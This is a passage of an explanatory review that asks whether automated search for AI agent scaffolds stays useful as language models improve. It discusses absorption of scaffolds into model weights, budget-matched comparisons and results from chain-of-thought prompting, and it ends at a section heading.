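# Whether automated agent design search keeps its value as base models improve

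## What is agent design search, and what would it mean for it to keep its value?

Automated agent design search uses a program, usually built around a language model, to search for the prompts, tools and control code that turn another language model into an agent, a system that works through a task in many steps instead of answering once. The field takes its name from *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), which argued that learned agent designs would replace hand-made ones, much as learned features had replaced hand-made ones in computer vision. Language models have improved a great deal since then, and a new model may do unaided what an older one could do only with a design found by search. Whether the search is still worth running depends on how its value is defined, and people define it in different ways.

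### Base model and scaffold

An agent consists of a base model and a scaffold. The base model is the trained language model, whose weights stay fixed. The scaffold, which many researchers call a "harness", is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model that make it an agent. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes a scaffold as calling the same model repeatedly, keeping a record between calls, and choosing later queries based on earlier answers.

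One of the plainest agents in use is mini-SWE-agent, which fixes software bugs. The base model reads a description of the bug and replies with a command for the computer's command line. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and asks the model for the next command. This repeats until the task is complete. The core loop takes about 100 lines of code, according to the blog post *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), and the command line is the only tool. Everything else, such as which file to open first or whether to run the tests, is left to the base model. The team behind SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, uses this agent to compare models because, with the same simple loop around every model, differences in score mostly reflect the models. Agent design search instead keeps the model fixed and varies the loop.

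Searches usually start from parts that researchers designed by hand. In chain-of-thought prompting, a few worked examples in the prompt lead the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer (Wei, Wang and colleagues, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2022). Self-consistency means sampling several answers to the same question and taking the most common one (Wang, Wei and colleagues, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, 2022). In self-refinement, one model drafts an answer, then repeatedly criticises and revises it (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, *Self-Refine*, 2023). In debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own (Du, Li and colleagues, *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, 2023). Debate is a simple multi-agent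 system, meaning a scaffold in which several model calls with different roles exchange messages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes more elaborate ones, including a panel of referees with different role descriptions and a round table of different base models.

### The search loop

In an agent design search, one model, the designer, writes a scaffold, and another, the executor, runs inside it on a set of validation tasks. A program scores the results, stores the scaffold with its score, and returns both to the designer for the next proposal. In Meta Agent Search, Hu and colleagues' method, the designer writes a single Python function called "forward", which takes in a task, calls the executor any number of times in any arrangement, and returns an answer. The designer works from an archive of all earlier agents and their scores. The archive starts with hand-made designs such as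 self-consistency and debate. A search on a set of small grid puzzles ran for 25 rounds with GPT-4 as designer and GPT-3.5 as executor, and cost about $500.

Later methods change parts of this loop. *GRAFT* (2026) lists several, including AFlow, which explores workflows by tree search, MaAS, which learns a "supernet" of possible agents, and systems that rewrite their own agent code. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave their designer the code, scores and running logs of every earlier attempt, and a typical run tried about 60 scaffolds. They formally define the best scaffold for a fixed base model M as the H that maximises the average reward over tasks when M runs inside H. Because this definition depends on M, a search returns the best scaffold it can find for one model, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the same scaffold suits the next.

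A good score during the search also doesn't guarantee much, because a procedure that keeps whatever scores well will keep some lucky designs and some that fit the quirks of the validation tasks. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) names overfitting to benchmark feedback as a typical limitation of Meta-Harness. The usual remedy is to measure the result on held-out tasks that play no part in the search. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) uses a strict version of this, with one set of tasks to supply experience, a second to determine whether to keep an edited scaffold, and a third to produce the reported score. The designer never receives the outcomes from the third set.

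### Models that deliberate by themselves

The hand-made parts date from a time when models answered almost immediately unless prompted otherwise. A reasoning-trained model has learned, mostly by reinforcement learning, to work through a long chain of thought before answering. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded DeepSeek-R1-Zero for correct final answers in the right format and did not constrain how it reached them. During training, its chains of thought grew longer, and it began to check its steps and explore alternatives without being taught to. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

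Checking one's steps looks a lot like self-refinement, and weighing alternatives looks a lot like debate. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the resemblance. They compared the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 on 8,262 problems with that of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same base, and had a third model label the text. With length held constant, R1's traces were more likely to contain a question followed by its answer (by 34.5 percentage points), a shift of perspective (21.3 points) and a reconciliation of opposing views (19.1 points). Text that reads like an argument may not work like one, but the researchers also improved a smaller model's accuracy by amplifying an internal feature associated with expressions of surprise in conversation. This gives some causal support to their view that the reasoning works like an argument.

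Absorption, as used here, means that a base model comes to do without a scaffold what the scaffold used to make it do. For example, if a model already argues with itself, a scaffold that makes it argue with copies of itself may add little. The evidence for absorption is mixed. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), a specialised scaffold for machine-learning engineering helped weaker models, but a plain one caught up with it on stronger models. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), however, reports that developer-supplied procedures still helped GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, on the interactive benchmark ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek-R1-Zero already deliberates privately, but Guo and colleagues still raised its score from 77.9% to 86.7% by adding self-consistency. Task length may explain part of the disagreement. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) holds that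 extra structure mainly makes up for weaker models on short problems, but also lets stronger models do more on complex ones.

### Three questions about value

"Does agent design search keep its value?" combines three questions. S(model, scaffold) denotes the success rate on held-out tasks, and the baseline is a simple scaffold, such as a single prompt or a bare loop.

- The gain from an old design is S(new model, old design) − S(new model, baseline), where the old design came out of a search with an earlier model.
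- The gain from a new search is S(new model, new design) − S(new model, baseline), where the search used the new model itself.
- Either gain at a matched budget uses a tougher baseline, one that may spend the same computation and see the same feedback as the searched design.

An old design can fail on a new model while a new search succeeds, because the old design may consist largely of fixes for errors the new model no longer makes. Hu and colleagues saw a mild form of this when a design with an elaborate feedback mechanism narrowly ranked first on GPT-3.5 but fell behind a simpler one on stronger models. Conversely, an old design might carry over so well that a new search finds nothing better. The new search would then show a large gain over the baseline but none over the old design.

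Budgets matter because scaffolds tend to call the model many times, and extra calls help by themselves. Du and colleagues found that one copy of ChatGPT solved 77.0% of a set of grade-school maths problems, a majority vote among three copies solved 81.0%, and three copies in debate solved 85.0%. Half of the gain therefore needed no debate, and the other half is uncertain because the margins of error are near four points. On long sums with two-digit numbers, one copy solved 67.0%, the vote 69.0% and debate 81.8%. Exchanging answers does seem to matter there, but each copy in a debate also answers more than once, so debate still had a larger budget than the vote.

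The cost can be far higher than that. An engineer at Anthropic had Claude build a video-game editor, once as a single agent and once inside a scaffold with a planner, a generator and an evaluator. The scaffold cost more than 20 times as much, but only its game could be played. This result comes from one prompt, and a fair comparison would have given the single agent twenty attempts and some way to pick the best.

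The search also has a budget, and Lee and colleagues include a control for it. In the control, the designer gets the same number of evaluations as in the full method, but writes each scaffold independently from the same starting point, without learning from earlier ones. If the control does as well, the full method's gains came from making many attempts, and learning from earlier ones added nothing.

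The number of attempts an agent gets can reverse a result. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compares a small open model in an optimised scaffold with a larger model from the same family in the original scaffold, using LawBench, a set of legal tasks. The small model leads by 16.05 points when each gets one attempt, but trails by 4.00 when each gets 64 and a single success is enough. The second comparison is useful in practice only if someone can recognise a correct answer among the 64, which is easy for code with good tests and hard for legal judgement.

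Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model solves 70% of tasks with the baseline, 71% with the old design and 78% with a newly searched one. The old design now adds little, but a new search still finds a better one. Even so, if the model solves 79% by voting over as many samples as the new design uses, there is no reason to run the search.

A small gain on a new model does not by itself prove a decline, either. When Madaan and colleagues applied self-refinement to maths problems in 2023, it added nothing to GPT-3.5 and 0.2 points to GPT-4, largely because the models could not find their own mistakes. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. On a task of writing a sentence with up to 30 required concepts, self-refinement added 9 points to GPT-3.5 and 30 to GPT-4. A small gain on maths today therefore doesn't show that newer models have absorbed the benefit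 of self-refinement, because there was almost no benefit on maths in 2023.

### Points gained and failures removed

Even once the question is settled, the choice of measure can change the answer. For example, a scaffold might raise an old model's score from 40% to 60% and a new model's from 85% to 90%. The gain has fallen from 20 percentage points to 5, so the design seems to be losing value. But the scaffold removes one third of the failures in both cases, from 60 to 40 per hundred tasks for the old model and from 15 to 10 for the new one. The share of failures removed is (score with scaffold − score without) ÷ (100 − score without).

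The two measures also diverge in real data. Wang and colleagues applied self-consistency, with 40 samples per question, to several models on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems. The table shows three of their results alongside the invented example and the result for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

| Case | Without (%) | With (%) | Points gained | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented old model | 40 | 60 | 20 | 33% |
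| Invented new model | 85 | 90 | 5 | 33% |
| UL2, MultiArith | 10.7 | 15.0 | 4.3 | 5% |
| LaMDA, MultiArith | 51.8 | 75.7 | 23.9 | 50% |
| PaLM, MultiArith | 94.7 | 99.3 | 4.6 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 86.7 | 8.8 | 40% |

Voting raised the scores of UL2 and PaLM by almost the same number of points. This hardly helped UL2, a weak model, but it removed nearly all of PaLM's remaining errors.

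Points are the right measure for someone paying for the scaffold. If the scaffold in the invented example adds one dollar to the cost of each task, every extra success costs five dollars with the old model and twenty with the new one. The share of failures removed is better for comparing models that start from different levels, which makes it better for detecting absorption. A fall in points may only mean that there are fewer failures left to fix, whereas a fall in the share suggests that the scaffold itself is helping less. The share also suits work in which errors accumulate. If an agent must get ten independent steps right, raising its success rate per step from 85% to 90% raises its chance of completing the task from about 20% to about 35%.

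However, the share becomes unstable when scores are near the top. At 95% on a hundred tasks, a single task is a fifth of all failures. Faulty tasks also distort the share. If five of the hundred have wrong answer keys, the new model in the example had only ten failures that any scaffold could remove, and it lost half of them rather than a third. The failures that remain with a stronger model are also presumably harder, so removing the same share of them is somewhat more of an achievement.

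Both measures are also net figures, so they can hide large gains and losses that offset each other. *TransHarness* (2026) reports a searched scaffold that raised a model's score on a software benchmark from 73.2% to 76.4%. The model gained 13.0 points from failures that became successes and lost 9.7 points from successes that became failures. The scaffold fixed almost half of the earlier failures, but the net reduction in failures was only 12%. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since an agent rarely does the same thing twice, but the new failures would still matter to a user whose tasks worked before.

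## Why might a stronger model stop needing a scaffold?

The main reason to expect scaffolds to lose value is that newer models may be able to do what the scaffolds did. Noam Brown, who works on reasoning at OpenAI, predicted in a June 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, that scaffolds would "eventually be washed away by scale". He cited the elaborate systems developers had built to get something like reasoning out of GPT-4o by calling it many times. Once OpenAI trained models that reasoned by themselves, he said, the old scaffolding in many ways made their answers worse. Brown accepted that a scaffold can be worth building for its benefit today, but advised developers not to spend six months on one that a new model might replace in six months.

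The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- A scaffold raises a model's score by making up for something the model does badly.
- Training makes later models do that thing well.
- Therefore the scaffold adds less to later models.

Both premises hold for only some scaffolds. To apply to scaffolds in general, and not just to one old scaffold, the argument also needs a third premise, that later models have no weaknesses a new scaffold could fix. For example, a model that has learned to check its algebra may then attempt week-long projects and fail at them for different reasons.

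### Two readings of "The Bitter Lesson"

Sceptics and defenders of agent design search both appeal to Sutton's (2019) essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which covers chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use far more computation eventually outperformed these programs. Sutton named "search and learning" as two methods that seem to scale without limit.

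Hu and colleagues base their prediction about agent designs on the pattern that "manually created artifacts become replaced by learned, more efficient solutions", and they cite the essay for it. Their examples include learned features and neural architecture search, in which a program looks for a good network layout. They say this search has found better image-recognition networks than people have designed.

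Sceptics expect a better-trained model to replace the whole scaffold, whether a person or a program wrote it. Brown similarly complained that much multi-agent research was too heuristic to follow Sutton's lesson.

Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" is good evidence against scaffolds that people write from their own ideas of how to think, although it generalises from only four fields. It doesn't address whether a discovery should end up in code or in weights. Agent design search and reinforcement learning both use computation to improve performance, and Sutton had no reason at the time to compare their returns per dollar. His game-playing examples don't clearly favour weights either. The winning chess and Go programs explored possible moves while they played, so a good part of their strength came from a search procedure that people had written around an evaluation of positions.

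In the essay, Sutton wanted agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Reusing last year's design with this year's model relies on what was already discovered, so it is closer to the mistake Sutton described than running the search again to discover a design for the new model.

### What a scaffold makes a model think, and what it gives the model

Some parts of a scaffold change how the model thinks, by making it plan, draft, compare or check. Other parts give it things that thinking can't produce, such as the contents of a file, the result of running a program, notes from last week or permission to send an email. The first premise leaves out the second kind because it treats every scaffold as a remedy for poor thinking. Brown's own example of something thinking can't produce was a person's date of birth. Without web access, a model either knows it or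 doesn't, and thinking longer yields at best an educated guess. Brown was also happy to give a chess-playing model a tool for checking whether a move is legal.

Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026) argue in *Training with Harnesses* that training can absorb a scaffold's benefit only as far as the model could reproduce that benefit from the question and its own knowledge. Planning and self-checking meet this condition. A scaffold that looks up similar past cases meets it in part, because a model can learn to compare cases but not the contents of the case file. Live web search, code execution and work in a changing environment do not meet it, although a model might still learn when to use them. To test a scaffold, they suggest removing the outside information it provides and measuring how much of the gain remains, since training might absorb that part.

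What a model needs from its scaffold can change as the model improves. A model that knows more needs fewer look-ups, and one with a command line can write its own notes, tests and small tools, so the designer no longer has to provide them. Gundlach, Zachary Brown and colleagues considered this possibility when they analyzed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the scores and costs of models in different scaffolds. They thought it less likely than scaffolds staying as important as they are or becoming more so, but offered this as a personal view because their data covered too little time to show a trend. The need for permissions is more certain to remain, since someone must still give even a very capable model the password to a company's database.

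### Training a scaffold into the weights

Reasoning-trained models are the best-known support for the second premise, but their makers changed many things at once. A cleaner test trains a model to reproduce what one particular scaffold made it do, removes the scaffold, and measures what is left. Three groups have done this in different ways:

- Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The model answered the bare question, while a frozen copy of it, which had read the scaffold's working, assigned probabilities to each next word of that answer. Training then moved the model's own probabilities towards those of the copy.
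- Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Zero*, first searched for a good scaffold. A reviewing agent then used it as private guidance to correct a 9-billion-parameter model's proposed actions before they ran. The model trained on these corrected runs and afterwards worked in mini-SWE-agent, the plain command-line loop.
- Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, also began with a search, then trained each model on its own best runs inside the searched scaffold. They tested the models before and after training, with and without that scaffold.

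The table gives scores out of 100. For the baseline, Zhao and colleagues use a direct answer, Ye and colleagues use mini-SWE-agent, and Tian and colleagues use the scaffold their search started from.

| Task and model size | Untrained, baseline | Untrained, scaffold | Trained, baseline | Trained, scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal charges, 8B (Zhao) | 55.3 | 60.2 | 69.5 | 68.4 |
| Chemical reaction types, 8B (Zhao) | 30.1 | 79.0 | 90.8 | 83.6 |
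| Average of three domains, 9B (Ye) | 23.3 | 41.7 | 44.3 | not given |
| Travel planning, 4B (Tian) | 16.4 | 29.7 | 29.0 | 37.9 |
| Travel planning, 9B (Tian) | 32.3 | 44.2 | 45.4 | 44.9 |
| Web navigation, 9B (Tian) | 25.6 | 34.4 | 21.6–23.1 | 32.7–33.1 |

In every row but the last, the trained model without the scaffold roughly matches or beats the untrained model with it. This is absorption, but the first two rows overstate it, because ordinary reinforcement learning without the scaffold brought the same model to 90.0 on the chemistry task and 62.4 on the legal one. Practice on the task therefore explains nearly all of the chemistry result, and the scaffold contributed about seven points to the legal result.

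In the legal task, the scaffold retrieved similar past cases for comparison. Late in training, 97.5% of a sample of the model's answers cited a specific past case, although the prompt no longer contained any. The model had learned to argue from precedent, so it had to recall cases or make them up. Its score still rose, but the citations would need checking.

When Zhao and colleagues put the old scaffold back around the trained model, both classification scores fell. In one example, a man with heart disease died after a fight, and the correct charge was negligent homicide. Without the scaffold, the trained model weighed this charge against intentional injury and named both. When the scaffold supplied five past cases, all of intentional injury, the model left out the correct charge.

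Tian and colleagues found that training and the scaffold were substitutes for the 9B model, which did no better with both than with either alone. The 4B model gained from each and did best with both. On web navigation, however, training replaced none of the scaffold's gain, most of which came from showing the model its two most recent web pages instead of one. They concluded that training can replace scaffold changes to what a model writes, but that changes to what it sees have to stay in the scaffold. This conclusion rests on one benchmark of each kind, which is weak support for a general rule, but the result is what the distinction between thinking and giving predicts.

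The training method also matters a great deal. In one comparison by Ye and colleagues, training on the reviewed runs gave a success rate of 30%, while alternatives, including imitating a stronger model and imitating runs made inside the searched scaffold, gave between 3% and 15%. A failed attempt to absorb a scaffold may therefore show only that the training method was poor. Models can also absorb a scaffold through reinforcement learning. In *SkillScaffold* (2026), models practised with written skills available. On training tasks where the skills had helped early on, success without them later rose by between 16.6 and 65.0 points on four benchmarks, though the rise on one could be chance. Some of the improvement presumably reflects ordinary practice on the same tasks.

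All of these researchers set out to make a model absorb a scaffold. A laboratory training its next general model usually has other goals, so its model would absorb a design found by an outsider's search only as a by-product. The experiments show that absorption is possible but give little evidence of how often it happens.

### When a model of the same size falls short

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, by Gai, Block and Restiski (2026), analyzes when training should fail to absorb a scaffold into a model's weights. The teacher is a base model inside a scaffold. A student model trains on full records of the teacher's calls and answers, then must produce the result in a single pass without the scaffold. If the student has the same size and architecture as the base model, any shortfall relative to the teacher measures what the scaffold adds beyond the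 weights.

The first experiments used tiny models, with two layers and about 0.68 million parameters, on two tasks. One was to write strings of 64 brackets of four types in which every bracket closes correctly (a Dyck language). The other was to solve five-by-five Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes a box to a target. The researchers also made an unfamiliar test set for each task, with reversed bracket frequencies for the first and puzzles that tend to need longer solutions for the second.

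The two scaffolds were backtracking and A* search. In backtracking, the model proposes a step, and a verifier estimates the chance V that the model will finish correctly, before and after the step. The scaffold retracts the step with probability 1 − V(after)/V(before), subject to a small minimum. For example, if a step cuts the chance of success from 80% to 20%, the scaffold retracts it 75% of the time. A* search, a standard path-finding algorithm, keeps a list of positions to explore and always expands the one with the lowest sum of moves made and estimated moves remaining. Here it considers only the two next moves that the model rates most likely.

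Students trained from scratch on the traces scored below even the unaided base model. Those that started as copies of the base model stayed close to its level, well short of the teacher, which used A* search to solve 99% of the familiar puzzles and 98% of the unfamiliar ones. The researchers varied the amount of training, the number of traces (from 1,000 to 20,000), the trace format and the share of ordinary examples mixed in. None of these changes closed the gap, which suggests that the students lacked the capacity to carry out the search.

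If capacity is the obstacle, giving the student more of it relative to the task should help. The researchers tried this in three ways:

- **A larger student.** With backtracking on Sokoban, the largest students overtook the teacher. With A* search the gap shrank from 65 points to 13 but never closed.
- **A simpler scaffold.** On the bracket task, a scaffold that simply deletes the last four symbols after a mistake was easier to learn. The paper describes the student as recovering the teacher's accuracy on familiar strings, which is generous. With a perfect verifier the teacher reached 99.6%, the base model 94.7% and the best student 97.0%, about half of the gain. On unfamiliar strings the teacher reached 87.3% and the best student 68.0%, barely above the base model's 65.0%.
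- **A longer chain of thought.** On arithmetic problems that take 20 steps, the researchers trained models to write out only the first few steps, or more, or all of them. Models that wrote few steps needed a scaffold to check each one. Accuracy without the scaffold jumped between 18 and 19 written steps, where it caught up with the scaffold's.

The arithmetic result is the one most relevant to current models, because reasoning-trained models have learned to write long chains of thought.

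### A problem that one pass can't solve

The researchers also proved a version of this limit, using the problem of finding a route. Take a map of N junctions joined by one-way streets, and ask whether any route leads from a start s to a target t. Suppose that the base model can answer only one kind of question, whether a street runs directly from u to v. This needs nothing more than looking up one cell in a table. A scaffold can turn such look-ups into a full answer by breadth-first search:

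1. Mark the start as visited and put it on a list of junctions to explore.
2. For each junction on the list, ask the model whether a street leads to each junction not yet visited.
3. Mark the newly reached junctions as visited and make them the new list.
4. Repeat until a round reaches nothing new, then answer yes if the target has a mark.

The scaffold makes at most N² queries, or a million for a thousand junctions, and stores little more than three marks per junction. The model never has to reason about the map as a whole.

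A student without the scaffold gets the whole map and must answer directly. It has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps before it produces a word, however large the map. This means it can solve only problems in TC0, the class of problems solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, including circuits with gates that take majority votes. Finding a route is in NL, the class of problems that a machine can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess. It is also one of the hardest problems in NL, because simple circuits can translate any other problem in the class into a question about routes. If a student could solve every map, all of NL would therefore be inside TC0. Most complexity theorists believe that it is not, though nobody has proved it, and if they are right, no student can solve every map without the scaffold.

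A chain of thought doesn't take the student beyond TC0 if its length is only proportional to the logarithm of the input's length n. For example, with two possible symbols, n = 1,000 and a chain of 20 symbols, there are 2²⁰ possible chains. That is about a million, or roughly n², which is few enough for a constant-depth circuit to check them all at once.

The theorem still allows a stronger model to absorb the scaffold's work in many cases. It concerns maps that grow without limit and a student that must never fail, so it doesn't rule out a large model handling every map a user is likely to bring. It also stops applying once the chain of thought is long enough for the model to carry out the breadth-first search in writing, including the lists that the scaffold kept in memory.

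### Competition mathematics, and wrapping the newer model

The researchers then tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B, a pretrained language model, using competition mathematics problems. Their scaffold was a tree of model calls. Each call at the bottom attempts the problem, and each call above reads several solutions and writes a new one. With four branches at each of three levels, the tree takes 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 calls.

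The tree of 85 calls solved 43.6% of the problems, while one call solved about 31%. The 1.7B-parameter student had to write out the whole process in one go. Its accuracy levelled off near 36%, about two-fifths of the way from one call to the full tree. It recovered most of the gain from small trees, but its accuracy collapsed when the trees were three levels deep. Adjusting more of the student's weights added only 2.2 points, but a 4B-parameter student surpassed the teacher.

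A sceptic can take this last result as evidence that a somewhat larger model does alone what the smaller one needed 85 calls to do, and can add that each generation of models has more capacity and longer chains of thought. A defender can reply that the 4B student overtook a teacher built on a 1.7B model, and that the 4B model could have had 85 calls too. The 4B model was also better at mathematics to begin with, so its score doesn't show how much of the scaffold it absorbed. Growth in capacity explains how a model catches up with an old scaffold, but it also makes every call inside a new scaffold more capable.

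Results from a stronger model give the defender some support. QED-Nano is a 4B model trained by reinforcement learning to write Olympiad proofs. Its developers' scaffold, which repeatedly merges proofs from a pool, raised its score on a proof benchmark from 40.0% to 56.9% but generated about 22 times as much text. Gai and colleagues tried their tree on the same model and found a clear gain with 40 calls but not with five to seven. A full record of the 40-call tree would be about 1.4 million tokens (word fragments) long, more than five times what the model can read at once, so no student model could train on it whole. A model that deliberates well may therefore not need small scaffolds but still gain from large ones. Neither test gave the model an equal budget without the scaffold, so repeated sampling might have done as well.

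The same model can benefit from a scaffold on one task but not on another. Ye and colleagues tested two strong models in scaffolds found by automated search. On AppWorld, where an agent works across simulated apps, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 16.1 points. GPT-5.6 Sol, which already succeeded in 96.4% of cases without a scaffold, lost 1.8 points, or one case in 56. On a chemistry task that involves working out which substances to make a compound from, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 25 points and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 16.

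The evidence against absorption is also narrow. Most of it comes from models thousands of times smaller than those in everyday use, and Gai and colleagues ran Qwen3-1.7B with its built-in reasoning switched off. Their student models learned only by imitating finished traces. They defend this choice because imitation is provably optimal when the student has enough capacity, but the same literature shows that it breaks down when capacity is short, and other kinds of training might do better there. Zhao and colleagues' 8B model did absorb its scaffolds without getting larger. However, those scaffolds made only two calls, the model had up to 8,192 tokens to reason with, and the scaffold could see reference solutions or labelled cases during training. The smallest trees in the mathematics experiment were also largely absorbable, so the two papers disagree less than their abstracts suggest.

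### Models trained inside their own scaffolds

Laboratories can train a model inside the scaffold they sell with it and adjust that scaffold to suit the model, so a searched design can also stop helping for reasons largely unrelated to absorption. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility for Anthropic's Claude models and its coding agent, Claude Code. The combination did exceptionally well on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research from its code, but the researchers can't tell from their data whether joint training was the cause. They also found that the same change of scaffold raised some models' scores and lowered others' on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants.

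Experiments on open models show more directly that training can fit a model to its scaffold. In *CoTrace* (2026), a model and its scaffold developed together. After supervised training, the model solved 24.7% of the bugs in SWE-bench Lite when using mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold new to it, down from 34.7% before any training. In its own scaffold, it solved 35.0% and submitted no fix for 64 bugs, compared with 155 in mini-SWE-agent, so much of the loss seems to have come from not finishing the job in an unfamiliar scaffold. The version trained by reinforcement learning didn't have this problem and solved 36.7% in mini-SWE-agent.

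One possible remedy is to train a model in several scaffolds at once, but results so far are mixed. In *Harness-S* (2026), a 4B model trained in several related scaffolds still outperformed models trained by other methods when it moved to Claude Code and to OpenClaw, another agent program, although it scored lower in both than in its original scaffold. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) could not establish whether gains carried over to a scaffold that the models had not trained in. In that study, average scores varied far more across scaffolds (2.1% to 9.3%) than across training methods (5.6% to 6.5%).

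If laboratories do this on a large scale, an old design could fail on a new model even if the model has absorbed nothing from it. Scores should differ between absorption and a poor fit. If the model has absorbed the design, its baseline score rises until the design has little to add. If the design fits poorly, the model scores below its baseline when using it, perhaps because it was trained to use different tools or submit its work differently. A new search could fix a poor fit by adapting the scaffold to the new model. But the resulting scaffold would have to compete with the laboratory's own, whose developers can change the model's weights as well as the scaffold's code.

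## Have hand-built scaffolds lost value as models improved?

Researchers have tried hand-built scaffolds on several generations of models. The simplest, an instruction to think step by step, has lost most of its value on models that reason without it. Larger scaffolds have lost some of their advantage over a simple loop on bug-fixing benchmarks as models improved, but on some longer and more open-ended tasks, only the stronger models reliably benefit from them.

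### Telling a model to think step by step

Chain-of-thought prompting is the natural precedent for the sceptics' argument, because newer models reason step by step without being prompted to. The original version includes worked examples, while a shorter one just adds the sentence "Let's think step by step".

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested both versions in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and three small open models from 2024. Mathstral was tuned for mathematical reasoning, Qwen2.5 was a general model with good reasoning scores, and Llama 3.1 had no special reasoning training. The table gives accuracy in per cent and, for the two kinds of worked example, shows the best result across different numbers of examples.

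| Model | Problem alone | With "Let's think step by step" | With human-written examples | With examples the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 77.7 |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 89.6 |

The sentence added 14.1 points to Llama's score but only 2.3 to each of the others. The other models' higher starting scores don't explain the difference, because the sentence removed 43% of Llama's failures but only 20% of Qwen's and 14% of Mathstral's. One problem asks how much water is left after someone mixes two drinks and spills a litre. Without the sentence, Llama began with a wrong answer of 16 litres, reached the correct 15 in its working, and then returned to 16. Mathstral worked through the steps first and answered 15.

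Human-written examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost ten points. Examples that Mathstral wrote itself did almost no harm, which supports the researchers' explanation that imitating an unfamiliar style distracts a model from the problem. But the scoring method can exaggerate the harm. With one human-written example, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program searched its output for an answer in the dataset's format, and 86.9% when the researchers asked Qwen to state the final number.

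Newer scaffolds can seem more useful than they are, because developers still commonly test new models with human-written examples. Mathstral scores 74% with such examples and 84% when given only the problem. A scaffold that raised its score from 74% to 84% would therefore appear to add 10 points, but would do no better than using no scaffold.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) combined results from over 100 papers with its own tests of 14 models, and found that chain-of-thought prompting produced much smaller gains outside maths and logic. The prompt therefore had less value to lose there as models improved.

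The models in the table were not reasoning-trained in the modern sense. *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested a reasoning-trained model, OpenAI's o1-mini, on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval. It solved 93.9% with a plain prompt and 94.1% with a chain of thought in the prompt, a difference well within chance. GPT-4o wrote the chain of thought because OpenAI's restrictions kept o1-mini from producing one on request. OpenAI advised developers against complex prompts with its reasoning models.

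DeepSeek's researchers similarly warned that worked examples might make R1 worse. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* after testing seven small reasoning models, five of them trained on R1's output. Either worked examples or the step-by-step sentence improved accuracy in 72% of comparisons on six sets of maths problems. Worked examples raised the accuracy of the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, from 10.0% to 43.3% on AIME 2024.

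The baselines in that study look faulty, though. Given the problem alone, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 36.7% of the AIME problems, more than three times as many as the 32-billion-parameter one, and both kinds of prompt lowered the smaller model's score. Some answers produced without these prompts contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning. Others were repetitive, and on AIME the largest model averaged 414 reconsiderations per problem, such as "Wait, perhaps". Worked examples cut that average to fewer than three. The prompts seem to have corrected a malfunction, so the result is weak evidence that a reasoning model needs them when it is working properly.

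Worked examples have kept more of their value in programming. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared an older and a newer model from each of three families on 195 Python functions from real projects. None of the models was reasoning-trained. When told to think step by step, Mistral-7B wrote about seven more correct functions, but the much larger Mistral-Large wrote about three fewer. Including two examples in the prompt added about seven correct functions for Mistral-7B and about nine for Mistral-Large.

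In the programming study, the examples were pairs of inputs and outputs, which help to show what the function should do. But a maths problem already states the full task, so a worked solution to a different problem adds no information needed to solve it.

Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the effect of a prompt changes differently across generations in each model family. Adding two examples to the prompt gained about eight functions with GPT-3.5 but two with GPT-4o. A prompt that also included deliberately wrong explanations gained about seven functions with GPT-3.5 and eight with GPT-4o, and it hurt Qwen2 but helped Qwen2.5. Differences of a few functions in 195 could easily be chance, so the family patterns are tentative.

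### Votes and test results

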